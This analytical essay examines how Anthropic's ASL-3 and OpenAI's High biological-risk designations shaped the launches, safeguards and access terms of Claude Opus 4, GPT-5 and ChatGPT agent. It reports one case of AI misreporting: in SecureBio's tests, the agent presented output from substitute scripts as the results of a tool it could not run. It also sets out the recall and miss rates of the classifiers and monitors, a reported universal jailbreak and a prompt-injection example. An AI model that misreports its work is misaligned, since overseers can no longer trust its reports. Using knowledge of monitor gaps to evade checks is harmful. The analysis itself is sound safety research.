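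OpenAI doesn't explain what the dates mark. They most likely identify snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training, but they might record when SecureBio received access. If they are snapshot dates, SecureBio can't have tested the helpful-only version before 26 July. It used that version for its harder tests, including the design of DNA fragments and the long virology task. Those tests, SecureBio's analysis and OpenAI's review of the results would all have had to fit into the 12 days before launch. A week before 26 July, Altman had already written that GPT-5 was coming soon.

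This suggests that the late results confirmed an existing plan more than they shaped it. OpenAI's stated reason for the designation supports this reading, since the company wanted to be ready for future updates and did not depend on any one score. By 26 July it also had working safeguards from ChatGPT agent. If SecureBio had found a sharp increase in danger, OpenAI would have had less than two weeks to strengthen those safeguards or change the launch date.

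The helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI did not designate High, is labelled 3 April 2025. That is 13 days before o3's release and one day before Altman announced that OpenAI would sell it separately. If the labels mean the same thing in both cases, OpenAI left almost the same interval before an ordinary launch as before a High one. This is mild evidence against a long pause for biological testing at the end of GPT-5's development, though there could have been a pause earlier. The labels also can't show when OpenAI finished training a model, made its designation or settled on a launch date.

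Other outside tests of GPT-5 took longer. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent three weeks examining the model for dangers from autonomous action. If METR finished by launch day, it had started by 17 July, the day ChatGPT agent came out. Nineteen biologists spent ten days attacking GPT-5 through the developer interface. These projects probably overlapped, so their lengths can't be added to give a waiting period.

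METR also noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have passed before it received access, because the risks it studied include theft of the model and its use inside the company. This applies less to biology, where the main fear is that a novice outside the company will gain access at launch. But a stolen helpful-only model would be dangerous before launch, and tests in the last few weeks can't undo months of weak security.

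### What people at the companies have said

Direct testimony about launch dates is sparse, and most of it comes from Anthropic. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's launch-day article in TIME, called Opus 4 the first real test of Anthropic's 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had safety measures capable of constraining them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, had spoken to the magazine earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing those measures. He said the company did not want to affect its customers and was trying to prepare in advance.

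Kaplan's remark is the closest thing to evidence that the date was under pressure. It implies that the safeguards were still incomplete within about three weeks of the conference, and that he thought finishing them late would hurt customers. But he did not say that Anthropic nearly missed 22 May, and work often finishes shortly before a deadline whether or not the deadline was at risk.

Anthropic's later accounts of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) emphasise the work that the policy prompted. In a February 2026 review, Anthropic described the RSP as a set of conditional commitments. In the revised policy, it named as a past success the RSP's "forcing function", a constraint that makes an organisation do work it might otherwise put off.

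The policy would have given people at Anthropic more reason to hurry than any other internal goal only if they believed that unfinished safeguards could block a launch. The early start on the classifiers is consistent with that belief, but also with a company that cared about biological risk and would have built them without a formal rule. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and outsiders can't easily check its claim about motivation. The new policy is milder, relying partly on published safety roadmaps, whose goals Anthropic says "are not hard commitments", and on Anthropic grading its own progress towards them.

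On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to narrow the range of insiders it had to defend against. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been a clarification that the company wanted settled before the standard took effect. The timing could also be a sign that readiness was a problem. If the old wording covered threats that Anthropic could not yet stop, the change removed a possible reason to delay the launch. No public statement establishes that the launch depended on the change.

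There is little comparable testimony for OpenAI. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. That report came before either High launch, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5, so not all testing was so brief. But the report suggests that OpenAI was under pressure that spring to shorten testing, which makes a hidden delay for safety less likely, though still possible.

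### Can a designation made after the safeguards are ready affect a launch?

A sceptic could object that the launches were bound to be on time. If a company designates a model only after finishing the required safeguards, its rule against releasing a designated model without them will never delay a launch.

The objection is about what a company does when its safeguards are unfinished, so Claude Sonnet 4 is a weak test of it. Anthropic had working ASL-3 classifiers on the day it released Sonnet 4 and still left that model under the baseline protections. This shows only that a company with finished safeguards doesn't designate every model. A better test is a model that was ready before its safeguards were.

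For Anthropic, that model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it kept under baseline protections in February, when the ASL-3 package wasn't in use. The sceptic would predict this, but the model was also weaker, which is a good independent reason for the decision. Opus 4 later did clearly better on some of Anthropic's tests of weapons-related skills. Anthropic also later prepared protections for the next model. The sceptic's explanation is possible, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer it.

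OpenAI's record fits the objection better. In April it released o3 without a High designation. It then spent part of the spring and summer strengthening its safeguards and testing them on o3. In July, once the full set was ready, it designated ChatGPT agent High, although the agent did no better than o3 on most biology tests. GPT-5 followed with the same safeguards, and its scores were also close to o3's. OpenAI could point to the agent's better research skills and to the early safeguards on o3. Still, we would expect roughly this order of events if OpenAI had waited to designate a model until doing so would cause little disruption.

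Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it reasoned that way. Building safeguards before they are needed, which is the aim of both companies' policies, would produce much the same timeline. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know when OpenAI's leaders first discussed designating o3 and what they knew then about the state of the safeguards.

A commitment can also lose its force if the company changes the terms before they apply. According to the post on Anthropic's safety commitments, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. That definition was to include warning-sign tests as well as the abilities that would trigger the higher level. An October 2024 revision changed how the levels worked, and Anthropic released Opus 4 without publishing the warning-sign tests. Anthropic told the post's author that the 2023 policy was outdated,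 that the newer one does include capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board must approve any changes. Under the 2023 policy, though, Anthropic might have had to finish those tests before releasing Opus 4.

The post also points out that Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's analysis of the 2026 revision, is more forgiving of changes to the rules. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This is a reasonable defence of an open revision, but it also implies that a written commitment to wait is weak evidence of what a company would do when waiting became expensive.

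Both companies also made their own decisions about when their safeguards were good enough. On the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and that OpenAI was still working on the patch. It argued that the remaining risk was acceptable because anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. OpenAI may have been right, since waiting for a system with no known weakness could delay a launch indefinitely. But a company can keep to its launch date much more easily if it can release a model before fixing a known jailbreak.

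## Stronger and weaker biological safeguards inside the same launch

Launch dates alone can't separate a designation's effect from everything else happening at the company at the time. Comparing related models partly solves this problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, to the same market, and gave only Opus 4 the heightened biological protections. OpenAI also protected some members of the GPT-5 family more heavily than others. If the safeguards made a model later, more expensive or harder to get, the more heavily protected model should show those effects more than the other, after allowing for its greater capability.

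### The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic ran its main biology tests on both models.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, average score | 42% ± 11 | 63% ± 13 | Control group: 25% ± 13 |
| Same trial, ratio to control group | 1.70 | 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8 |
| First virology task | 55% | 83% | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% |
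| Second virology task | 63.5% | 72% | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern at 27 of 33 |

Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly less capable than Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

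Parts of this comparison are weak. In the planning trial, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released, though it didn't expect more testing to change its decision. The published ranges for the two models overlap slightly. The two models did equally well on the weapons questions, and both did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand.

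Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither result was evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but its policy asks for evidence of safety, which is a stricter standard. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 63.5%.

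Anthropic had other evidence, chiefly Deloitte's assessment and a planning ratio well under the limit, and the decision seems defensible. But a stricter reading of the same results could have put both models under ASL-3. This would have mattered commercially, because Sonnet 4 was the model Anthropic offered to free users. No public evidence suggests that commercial considerations influenced the decision.

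### What ASL-3 added to Opus 4

Opus 4 had the same baseline protections as Sonnet 4, and Anthropic added further layers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the aim was to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and short-lived, since a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

The first layer is the bioweapons classifiers, which can stop an answer while the model is producing it. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful monitors on past conversations. These offline monitors can't block anything, but they let Anthropic estimate how often attackers get past the classifiers and how often the classifiers stop innocent users.

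Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks. They look for stolen access keys too, particularly those of vetted organisations that Anthropic has exempted from some blocking. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. A more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix, because it could require a new kind of defence.

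A customer who never asks about pathogens would barely notice these safeguards. One of Anthropic's tests suggests the change was narrow. The company sent its models tens of thousands of requests that broke its rules, on subjects from cyberattacks to hate speech and biological weapons. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them, and the safeguards eliminated every harmful answer to the biology prompts. Sonnet 4, without ASL-3, scored 98.99%.

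The safeguards therefore changed the outcome for about one in 300 requests, even though all the requests were harmful. They brought Opus 4 close to the level of the less capable model in the same launch, which could provide fewer dangerous details about biology. Because the test included no legitimate requests, it can't show how many legitimate biology questions the classifiers blocked. Anthropic expected wrongful blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

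### What the classifiers cost to run

Anthropic gave no figure for the "moderate" computing overhead of the Opus 4 classifiers. The closest published figures come from research before and after Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 23% overhead for the system in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025). That system also refused 0.38% of production traffic, or about one exchange in 260. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the overhead and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

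For Opus 4, Anthropic used smaller classifiers than in an earlier public test of the method and aimed for fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust. Anthropic therefore limited the burden on its customers and its computing load partly by accepting a risk of weaker protection. This effect of launching a commercial product under ASL-3 was on the strength of the safeguards, not on the product's release date or features.

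A classifier of a given size raises the cost of running a large model by a smaller percentage than it would for a small one. Opus 4 was presumably the more expensive of the two models to run, so Anthropic's first designation applied to the one that could more easily absorb the added cost.

The computation that classifiers require later fell. Cunningham and colleagues first built a classifier that checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. This caught more attacks than the previous generation of classifiers but used about 50% more computation. They then added a much lighter first check, a linear probe, which checks the calculations the main model is already making for signs of harmful content. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to a second stage, which uses more computation. The full system used one-fortieth of the computation of their first classifier, and in a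 trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000.

These figures suggest an overhead of about 1%, if the previous generation's overhead was roughly the research system's 23%. The paper doesn't establish that the two were the same, but even a rough estimate gives an idea of how quickly the extra computation stopped being a serious reason to leave a model without classifiers.

### Price tiers and safety tiers

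Opus 4 looked more exclusive than Sonnet 4. Developers paid $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Opus 4 and $75 per million it generated, five times Sonnet 4's prices of $3 and $15. In the Claude app, only paying subscribers could use Opus 4, while Sonnet 4 was free to try.

Neither difference was an effect of ASL-3. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 under its baseline protections, had the same prices as Claude Opus 4 and was also limited to paying subscribers in the app.

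Opus 4 cost the same as its predecessor, so Anthropic did not visibly charge customers for the classifiers. It may have paid for them out of its margin or out of savings that would otherwise have lowered the price, but outsiders can't tell which.

The designation also did not keep Opus 4 off other companies' platforms. Anthropic sold both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through its own developer interface and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. ASL-3 requires protection on third-party platforms too, and Anthropic says its classifiers worked consistently across them, with some technical differences in offline monitoring and rapid response. Anthropic did not need to restrict access by starting on its own servers and adding the cloud services later, as a company with unfinished safeguards might have done.

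A student whose question the Opus 4 classifier blocked by mistake could ask Sonnet 4 instead. An attacker could do the same, so Anthropic's decision makes sense only if Sonnet 4 would give an attacker too little help to matter much.

### Coverage within the GPT-5 family

OpenAI's division between stronger and weaker safeguards was less obvious. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to the fast gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers can also choose the even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano.

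| Model | Model it replaced | Treated as High in biology | Biological monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, including its "pro" setting | o3 and o3 pro | Yes | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | No separate designation | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1 nano | No designation given | None described |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | No designation given | None described |

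OpenAI applied the High designation to gpt-5-thinking but extended both the monitoring and the scanning of accounts for misuse to gpt-5-thinking-mini. It doesn't explain this choice in the system card. One practical reason is that an attacker could otherwise have reached the usage limit on gpt-5-thinking and continued, unmonitored, on the smaller model that replaces it.

Gpt-5-thinking and its mini version were also fairly close in ability, at least in medicine, scoring 46.2% and 40.3% on a hard set of health questions, while gpt-5-main scored 25.5%. The questions don't measure weapons knowledge, but the scores suggest why OpenAI might have worried more about a small reasoning model than about a larger one that answers quickly.

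The mini model received heightened safeguards without a designation of its own, just as o3 had received an early version of them that spring. OpenAI's protections didn't exactly match its designations, so it is harder to tell what the designation itself changed.

It is less clear what biological safeguards gpt-5-main and the nano model had. OpenAI gave all the GPT-5 models safe-completions training, which teaches a model to give as much of an answer as is safe when it might otherwise refuse. But OpenAI describes its biological safeguards, including the monitors and account bans, only in connection with the other two models. Most likely, gpt-5-main and the nano model launched with ordinary safety training and OpenAI's general rules, though OpenAI may have run some biological monitoring on them without mentioning it.

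In ChatGPT, the level of protection could vary within a single conversation, because the router might send an easy question to one model and a harder follow-up to another. Claude customers chose between the more and less protected models by name.

### Did the whole family wait?

Anthropic released Opus 4 on the same day as Sonnet 4, and OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking on the same day as gpt-5-main. This rules out the simplest kind of delay, in which a company releases the less dangerous model on schedule and holds the other back until its safeguards are ready.

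Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 doesn't rule out a delay to the whole family. If Sonnet 4 was ready at the start of May and the Opus 4 classifiers needed two more weeks, Anthropic might well have held Sonnet 4 for a joint launch at its conference, and the two models would still have appeared together. The comparison holds the launch date constant, which is useful for studying price or access but a serious weakness for studying delay.

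A long delay is less plausible. If the safeguards had threatened to hold up Opus 4 for months, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 alone and earned money from it in the meantime. Anthropic also can't have finished training either model before March 2025, because it trained both on public internet data that ran up to that month. That left seven to twelve weeks before the launch on 22 May, depending on when in March the data ended, and Anthropic had to fit the rest of the training and the final tests into that time. A finished model could have waited days or a few weeks, but not several months.

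The GPT-5 models are weaker evidence. OpenAI designed GPT-5 as one system in which a router chooses between fast and slow models, so it couldn't have released gpt-5-main early without giving up the product it had been promising since February. If the safeguards for gpt-5-thinking had been late, the rest of the launch would probably have been late too.

### Later siblings, from 2025 to 2026

The division between Opus and Sonnet lasted about four months. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, the same rules that applied to Opus 4 and 4.1, as thezvi pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The cheaper line moved into the stricter safety tier but kept Sonnet 4's price, which is further evidence that the price and safety tiers were separate.

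Anthropic's smallest model went without the heightened protections for longer. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, described Haiku 4.5 as "not a frontier model", and Anthropic released it under the baseline ASL-2 standard. For a while, the company again had one recent model without those protections, this time a size smaller.

By the autumn of 2026 that exception had also ended. Anthropic now uses a threshold called CB-1, which covers much the same ability as CBRN-3 but only for known chemical and biological weapons. According to summaries on its *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026), the company treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having this ability, and all three have corresponding classifiers. For Haiku 5.5 it relied on automated tests alone and skipped the trials with human participants and experts, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic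 evidently found it easier to accept the designation than to investigate fully whether a small model needed it.

Models in the same generation still have different biological safeguards, but the baseline is now higher. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same safeguards as the earlier Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has a broader set, also used on Claude Fable 5.1, which restricts biology research that could be used for good or harm. The release dates still give no sign that stronger safeguards delay a model, since Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. But the broader safeguards change what the product can be used for, which the 2025 classifiers on Opus 4 mostly did not. A biologist with a legitimate question in a restricted area may now get a fuller answer from Sonnet 5.5 than from the more capable Opus 5.5.

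## What the High designation changed in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent launched with some features missing and others restricted. For nearly all of the missing features, OpenAI gave a reason other than the biological designation. The launch was OpenAI's first under a High designation, and the company had warned a month earlier that such a designation might mean turning features off.

### The missing features and OpenAI's reasons

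Many of the limits were a response to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping an AI system will follow them. Suppose the agent is logged in to a user's email and opens a page with an invisible instruction to forward the latest messages to a stranger. If the agent complies, the user's private data is exposed even though the user never asked for anything dangerous.

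| Limit at launch | Effect on the user | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The agent couldn't draw on what ChatGPT remembered about the user | Prompt injection |
| Restricted terminal network | Code could fetch only images, certain datasets and related information | Prompt injection |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, such as email or banking, the agent paused if the user stopped watching | Prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests |
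| Confirmations | The agent asked before buying something or sending an email | Prompt injection and mistakes |
| Refusal of some financial and privacy tasks | No account transfers, gambling or searches for private personal data | Harmful or high-stakes requests |
| Blocked websites | The agent couldn't open certain sites | Harmful or illegal activity |
| Unfinished slideshow tool | Users couldn't upload an existing slideshow for editing | Still in beta |
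| No detailed help with high-risk biology | Some researchers got only general answers | Biological risk |

OpenAI's own test results make the prompt-injection explanation credible. OpenAI tried attacks designed to make the agent fetch private data and pass it on. Without its outer defences, the model resisted 67% of them, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. Since about a third of these attacks got past the model and similar ones could expose a user's memories, there is a good case for withholding memory from the agent regardless of its biological knowledge.

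Operator already had watch mode and confirmations in January 2025, before the designation, and it also refused banking transactions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) presents these measures as protection against mistakes and injected instructions. It rates that version of Operator "Low" for biological risk because the model succeeded only 1% of the time on tasks such as running protein-structure software. Operator kept watch mode in May, when OpenAI (2025) replaced its model with one based on o3 that was still below High. The July designation therefore can't have been the original reason for watch mode, though it may have given OpenAI another reason to keep it.

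The terminal restriction is harder to classify. The agent runs code in a terminal, and a terminal that can't freely download software is less useful for both biological design and leaking data. In SecureBio's tests, the agent couldn't install or run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. OpenAI doesn't say whether the network restriction caused this failure, but a limit meant to stop data theft may also have made the agent less useful for biology.

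OpenAI had no obvious motive to hide a biological reason for removing features. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it advertised its biological protections as its "most comprehensive safety stack to date" and listed threat modelling, refusal training, automated monitors and enforcement. If OpenAI had also disabled memory or restricted the terminal because of biological risk, we would expect it to have listed those changes too.

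### What the agent wouldn't explain

The designation mainly affected what the agent would tell people about biology. OpenAI divided biological content into three categories, which Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares to a traffic light:

- **Weaponisation (red)** means help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as getting around the checks that companies make on DNA orders. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all such requests.
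- **High-risk dual use (yellow)** means help that would make a real difference to someone trying to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. "Dual use" means that the same knowledge can serve research or harm. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed, practical help here.
- **Low-risk dual use (green)** means general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to carry out an experiment. The agent could give these normally.

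Legitimate users lost the most help in the yellow category, which OpenAI acknowledges can include work on vaccines and treatments. A vaccine researcher who asked how to grow more of a virus in cell culture might get an overview but not a usable protocol. Here the designation came closest to changing the product's scope, because detailed help with such experiments is a recognisable use of it. OpenAI planned to restore that help only for vetted customers.

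The restrictions had little effect on most customers, since OpenAI was selling the agent as a way to prepare for meetings, build spreadsheets, plan trips and shop. Biologists already faced some of the restrictions before the agent launched, because o3 had an early version of the safeguards.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but outside experts also warned that the model might directly help trained biologists make and deploy known threats. OpenAI decided to guard against that before launch, which is partly why the restriction affected specialists. This may explain why OpenAI withheld detailed help even with questions only a trained biologist would think to ask.

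To see how well the training worked, OpenAI compared the agent with o4-mini, an earlier model that it had not designated High.

| Test prompts | Safe answers from o4-mini | Safe answers from ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts from biologists trying to extract forbidden help | 77.9% | 87.9% |
| Risky prompts resembling ordinary use | 90.5% | 96.9% |

Unsafe answers fell from 22.1% to 12.1% on the hard prompts and from 9.5% to 3.1% on the others. The two models differ in more than their biological training, so the training may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI also checked the agent's answers from outside the model because it still answered about one in eight of the hard prompts unsafely.

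### How the two-stage monitor works

The outside check combines two other models, a fast topic classifier and a slower reasoning monitor. Suppose a user asks the agent to research a virus and write a laboratory plan:

1. The topic classifier decides whether the text concerns biology. If it doesn't, the conversation continues as usual.
2. If it does, the classifier passes the text to the reasoning monitor, which works out which of OpenAI's categories it belongs to, if any.
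3. If the monitor finds weaponisation content or detailed high-risk help, the system blocks it.
4. The system repeats these checks during each turn of the conversation, covering the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer.

Checking an agent's tool use is important because someone could pursue a harmful project through searches and downloads without asking for an incriminating final answer. OpenAI ran the system on all of the agent's traffic. Using the fast classifier first presumably saved computation, since most requests don't involve biology.

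OpenAI published recall and precision figures for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant material that a system catches, and precision is the share of flagged material that is relevant.

| Stage | What it looks for | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | Examples representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or detailed high-risk help | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

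Missing a biology question is a more serious error for the topic classifier than flagging a travel question by mistake, because the reasoning monitor should quickly clear the travel question but never checks what the classifier misses. OpenAI therefore set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted that about a quarter of what it passed on would concern something else.

If the reasoning monitor wrongly flags an item, the user may not get an answer. Its precision in the test was 0.647, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were not in the target category. Its recall implies that it also missed about 12 target items for every 100 it flagged.

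OpenAI filled the test with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and with borderline cases that biology experts had to label by hand, so the 35% figure doesn't measure the share of blocked biologists who had asked harmless questions. Ordinary questions about cell division or hay fever should be much easier to classify, but dangerous requests are also much rarer in ordinary use, which tends to lower precision.

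An invented example shows how these two effects can combine. Of 10,000 biology conversations, 100 contain target material. The monitor catches 84 of those and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than half of its 183 flags are wrong, so its precision is worse than in OpenAI's test, yet 99% of the harmless conversations continue undisturbed. OpenAI didn't publish the share of harmless conversations that its system blocked, so we don't know what biologists actually lost. It did acknowledge that favouring recall would sometimes block safe uses.

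The layers should protect better together than separately. If the model answers 12.1% of hard prompts unsafely and the reasoning monitor misses 16.2% of those answers, about 2% of hard prompts would get an unsafe answer past both. This estimate combines results from different test sets and assumes that the layers fail independently. A skilled attacker would look for prompts that defeat both, so their success rate could be much higher.

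OpenAI also warned that, because users can watch the agent work, forbidden information might appear briefly in its visible steps or in a summary of its reasoning, even if the system then blocked the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

### Account bans and human review

A determined person can try again after one answer is blocked. OpenAI believed an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice. It therefore scanned conversations for signs of weapons work and had people, including specialists in biological threats, review suspicious accounts. It could ban users, try to stop them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

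OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its hired attackers, and its reviewers banned every attacker who was active. The trial shows that the process could catch people openly trying to break the rules, but not how often reviewers would ban an innocent virologist.

OpenAI had already promised automated and human monitoring for abuse when it launched Operator. The designation added specialist reviewers and a system built around biological threats. For ordinary customers, the main effect was some loss of privacy, since a reviewer might read a conversation that looked suspicious.

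### Who got the agent, and when

OpenAI released the agent in stages, and free users did not get access. Subscribers to Pro, the $200-a-month plan, were to get it by the end of launch day, 17 July. Subscribers to Plus, which cost $20 a month, and to Team, a plan for small groups, were to get it over the next few days. Large organisations and universities were to follow some weeks later.

OpenAI said that "higher-than-expected demand" had delayed the second stage, and that Plus and Team users would start getting access the following Monday, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025). On 24 July, OpenAI announced that all Pro, Plus and Team users had the agent and apologised for the delay. Enterprise and education customers got it on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

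The High designation for biological risk is a poor explanation for this order. The designation and the monitor both applied from the first day, so Pro users were already using the product under the full safeguards. OpenAI might still have wanted to watch a small group before admitting more people, as it had with Operator, when it said the limited release would let it monitor use and strengthen safeguards. But it attributed the agent's delay to demand.

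The message limits don't look like a biological safeguard either. Pro users got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40, but OpenAI sold extra use to anyone who wanted it. Only new requests counted towards the limits, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, and answers to the agent's questions during a task did not. Such limits may slow down an attacker, and OpenAI had listed rate limits among its defences against large-scale abuse of Operator. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have sold extra use if it had relied on the limits to contain a biological threat.

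The timing of the European launch is less clear. At launch, OpenAI was "still working on enabling access" for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It gave no reason. About a week later, BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) reported that the agent had reached Europe. Its writer, who describes himself as a user in Europe, had already used the agent but doesn't name his country. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) reported that the EEA and Switzerland were still waiting because of "compliance and infrastructure updates".

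In either case, OpenAI had already withheld a feature with no biological designation from European customers. Its *ChatGPT release notes* show that in May 2025 individual subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK could not link deep research to services such as Dropbox.

### Compared with Operator and deep research

ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a long report. OpenAI had not designated either tool High, so their launches give some idea of how it would have released the agent without the designation.

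| | Operator | Deep research | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release in 2025 | January, US Pro users only | 2 February, Pro users | 17 July, Pro users |
| Access for Plus users | Not as a separate product | From 25 February | By 24 July |
| Access for enterprise customers | Not as a separate product | From 25 February | 8 August |

Plus users waited 23 days for deep research and at most a week for the agent. Enterprise customers waited about three weeks for each. According to Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users*, Plus users could initially make ten deep research requests a month. That was a quarter of their later allowance for the agent. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT Plus subscribers now enjoy deep research feature* (2025) reported OpenAI's explanation that deep research required a lot of computation, which had also kept it from free users.

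Operator's release was narrower still. It reached Pro users in several other countries in February, but The Decoder noted that the EU and Switzerland had to wait. They got it about a month later, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Operator AI Agent Rolled Out in More Countries to Pro Users*. OpenAI therefore released its first High product to more people, and faster, than either of its predecessors. The designation may still have limited access, since OpenAI had more experience with agents by July and perhaps more computing power, but any effect was too small to see.

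Users also gained features. The o3 version of Operator had no terminal, which OpenAI had mentioned when explaining why it remained below High in biology. Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a restricted terminal. The agent could also draw on a user's email and files, produce spreadsheets and slideshows, and repeat tasks on a schedule. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, which was 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Leaving out the terminal again would have been an obvious way to limit biological risk by narrowing the product.

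The losses were modest. OpenAI closed the separate Operator site weeks after the launch because the agent could do the same work. It kept the original deep research as a menu option for people who preferred its slower, more detailed reports. OpenAI describes the two-stage monitor as covering the agent's traffic and doesn't mention deep research, so it is unclear how strongly that option was protected. A gap in protection would matter because deep research offered a weaker version of the source-gathering skill that had worried SecureBio.

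## Access for developers and biologists

ChatGPT agent was available only inside ChatGPT, where each user has an account with OpenAI. GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its API (application programming interface). Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their products, and OpenAI often can't tell who is asking a question through it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to decide how to treat legitimate biologists, who sometimes need answers that the new safeguards withhold.

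### The terms for GPT-5's developers

Suppose a company uses gpt-5-thinking to run a study app for biology students, and one of its 10,000 users tries to get instructions for growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI sees a harmful request from the company's account but can't easily tell whether the company or one of its users is responsible. If OpenAI cuts off the company, the other 9,999 students lose the app too.

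OpenAI added a "safety_identifier" field to the API, which developers can use to label each request by end user. OpenAI can then investigate or ban one person without cutting off the app's other users. The developer is also less likely to lose API access because of one person's misuse.

The field was optional at launch, and most of OpenAI's stricter terms were things it might do in particular cases.

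| Subject | In force at launch | What OpenAI reserved the right to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling end users apart | An optional field | Revoke access if a developer with repeated harmful requests declined to use the field |
| Checking answers | Automated monitoring of all traffic | Hold back a flagged user's answer until the check finished, or interrupt an answer partway through |
| Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep | Screening for biological and chemical risk | Act against the customer if the screening found harmful content |
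| Developer's identity | No general requirement stated | Ask for identity or payment details, and block or limit developers who hadn't given them |
| Attempts to evade the safeguards | A search for warning signs | Review the account by hand, or suspend it |

Delayed output would matter most in products that display text as the model writes it. A flagged user might see nothing until OpenAI's monitor had cleared the whole answer. Other users would see no difference, unless OpenAI suspected the developer and held back output for the whole app.

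Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store what the model writes for them. OpenAI still screened that output for biological and chemical risk, so customers couldn't avoid the check by negotiating such an agreement. But OpenAI presumably has less evidence to review afterwards if it hasn't kept the text. Anthropic was working on a similar problem in September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. It planned a system that would store data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control, and until that was ready it let eligible customers use the model with zero data retention.

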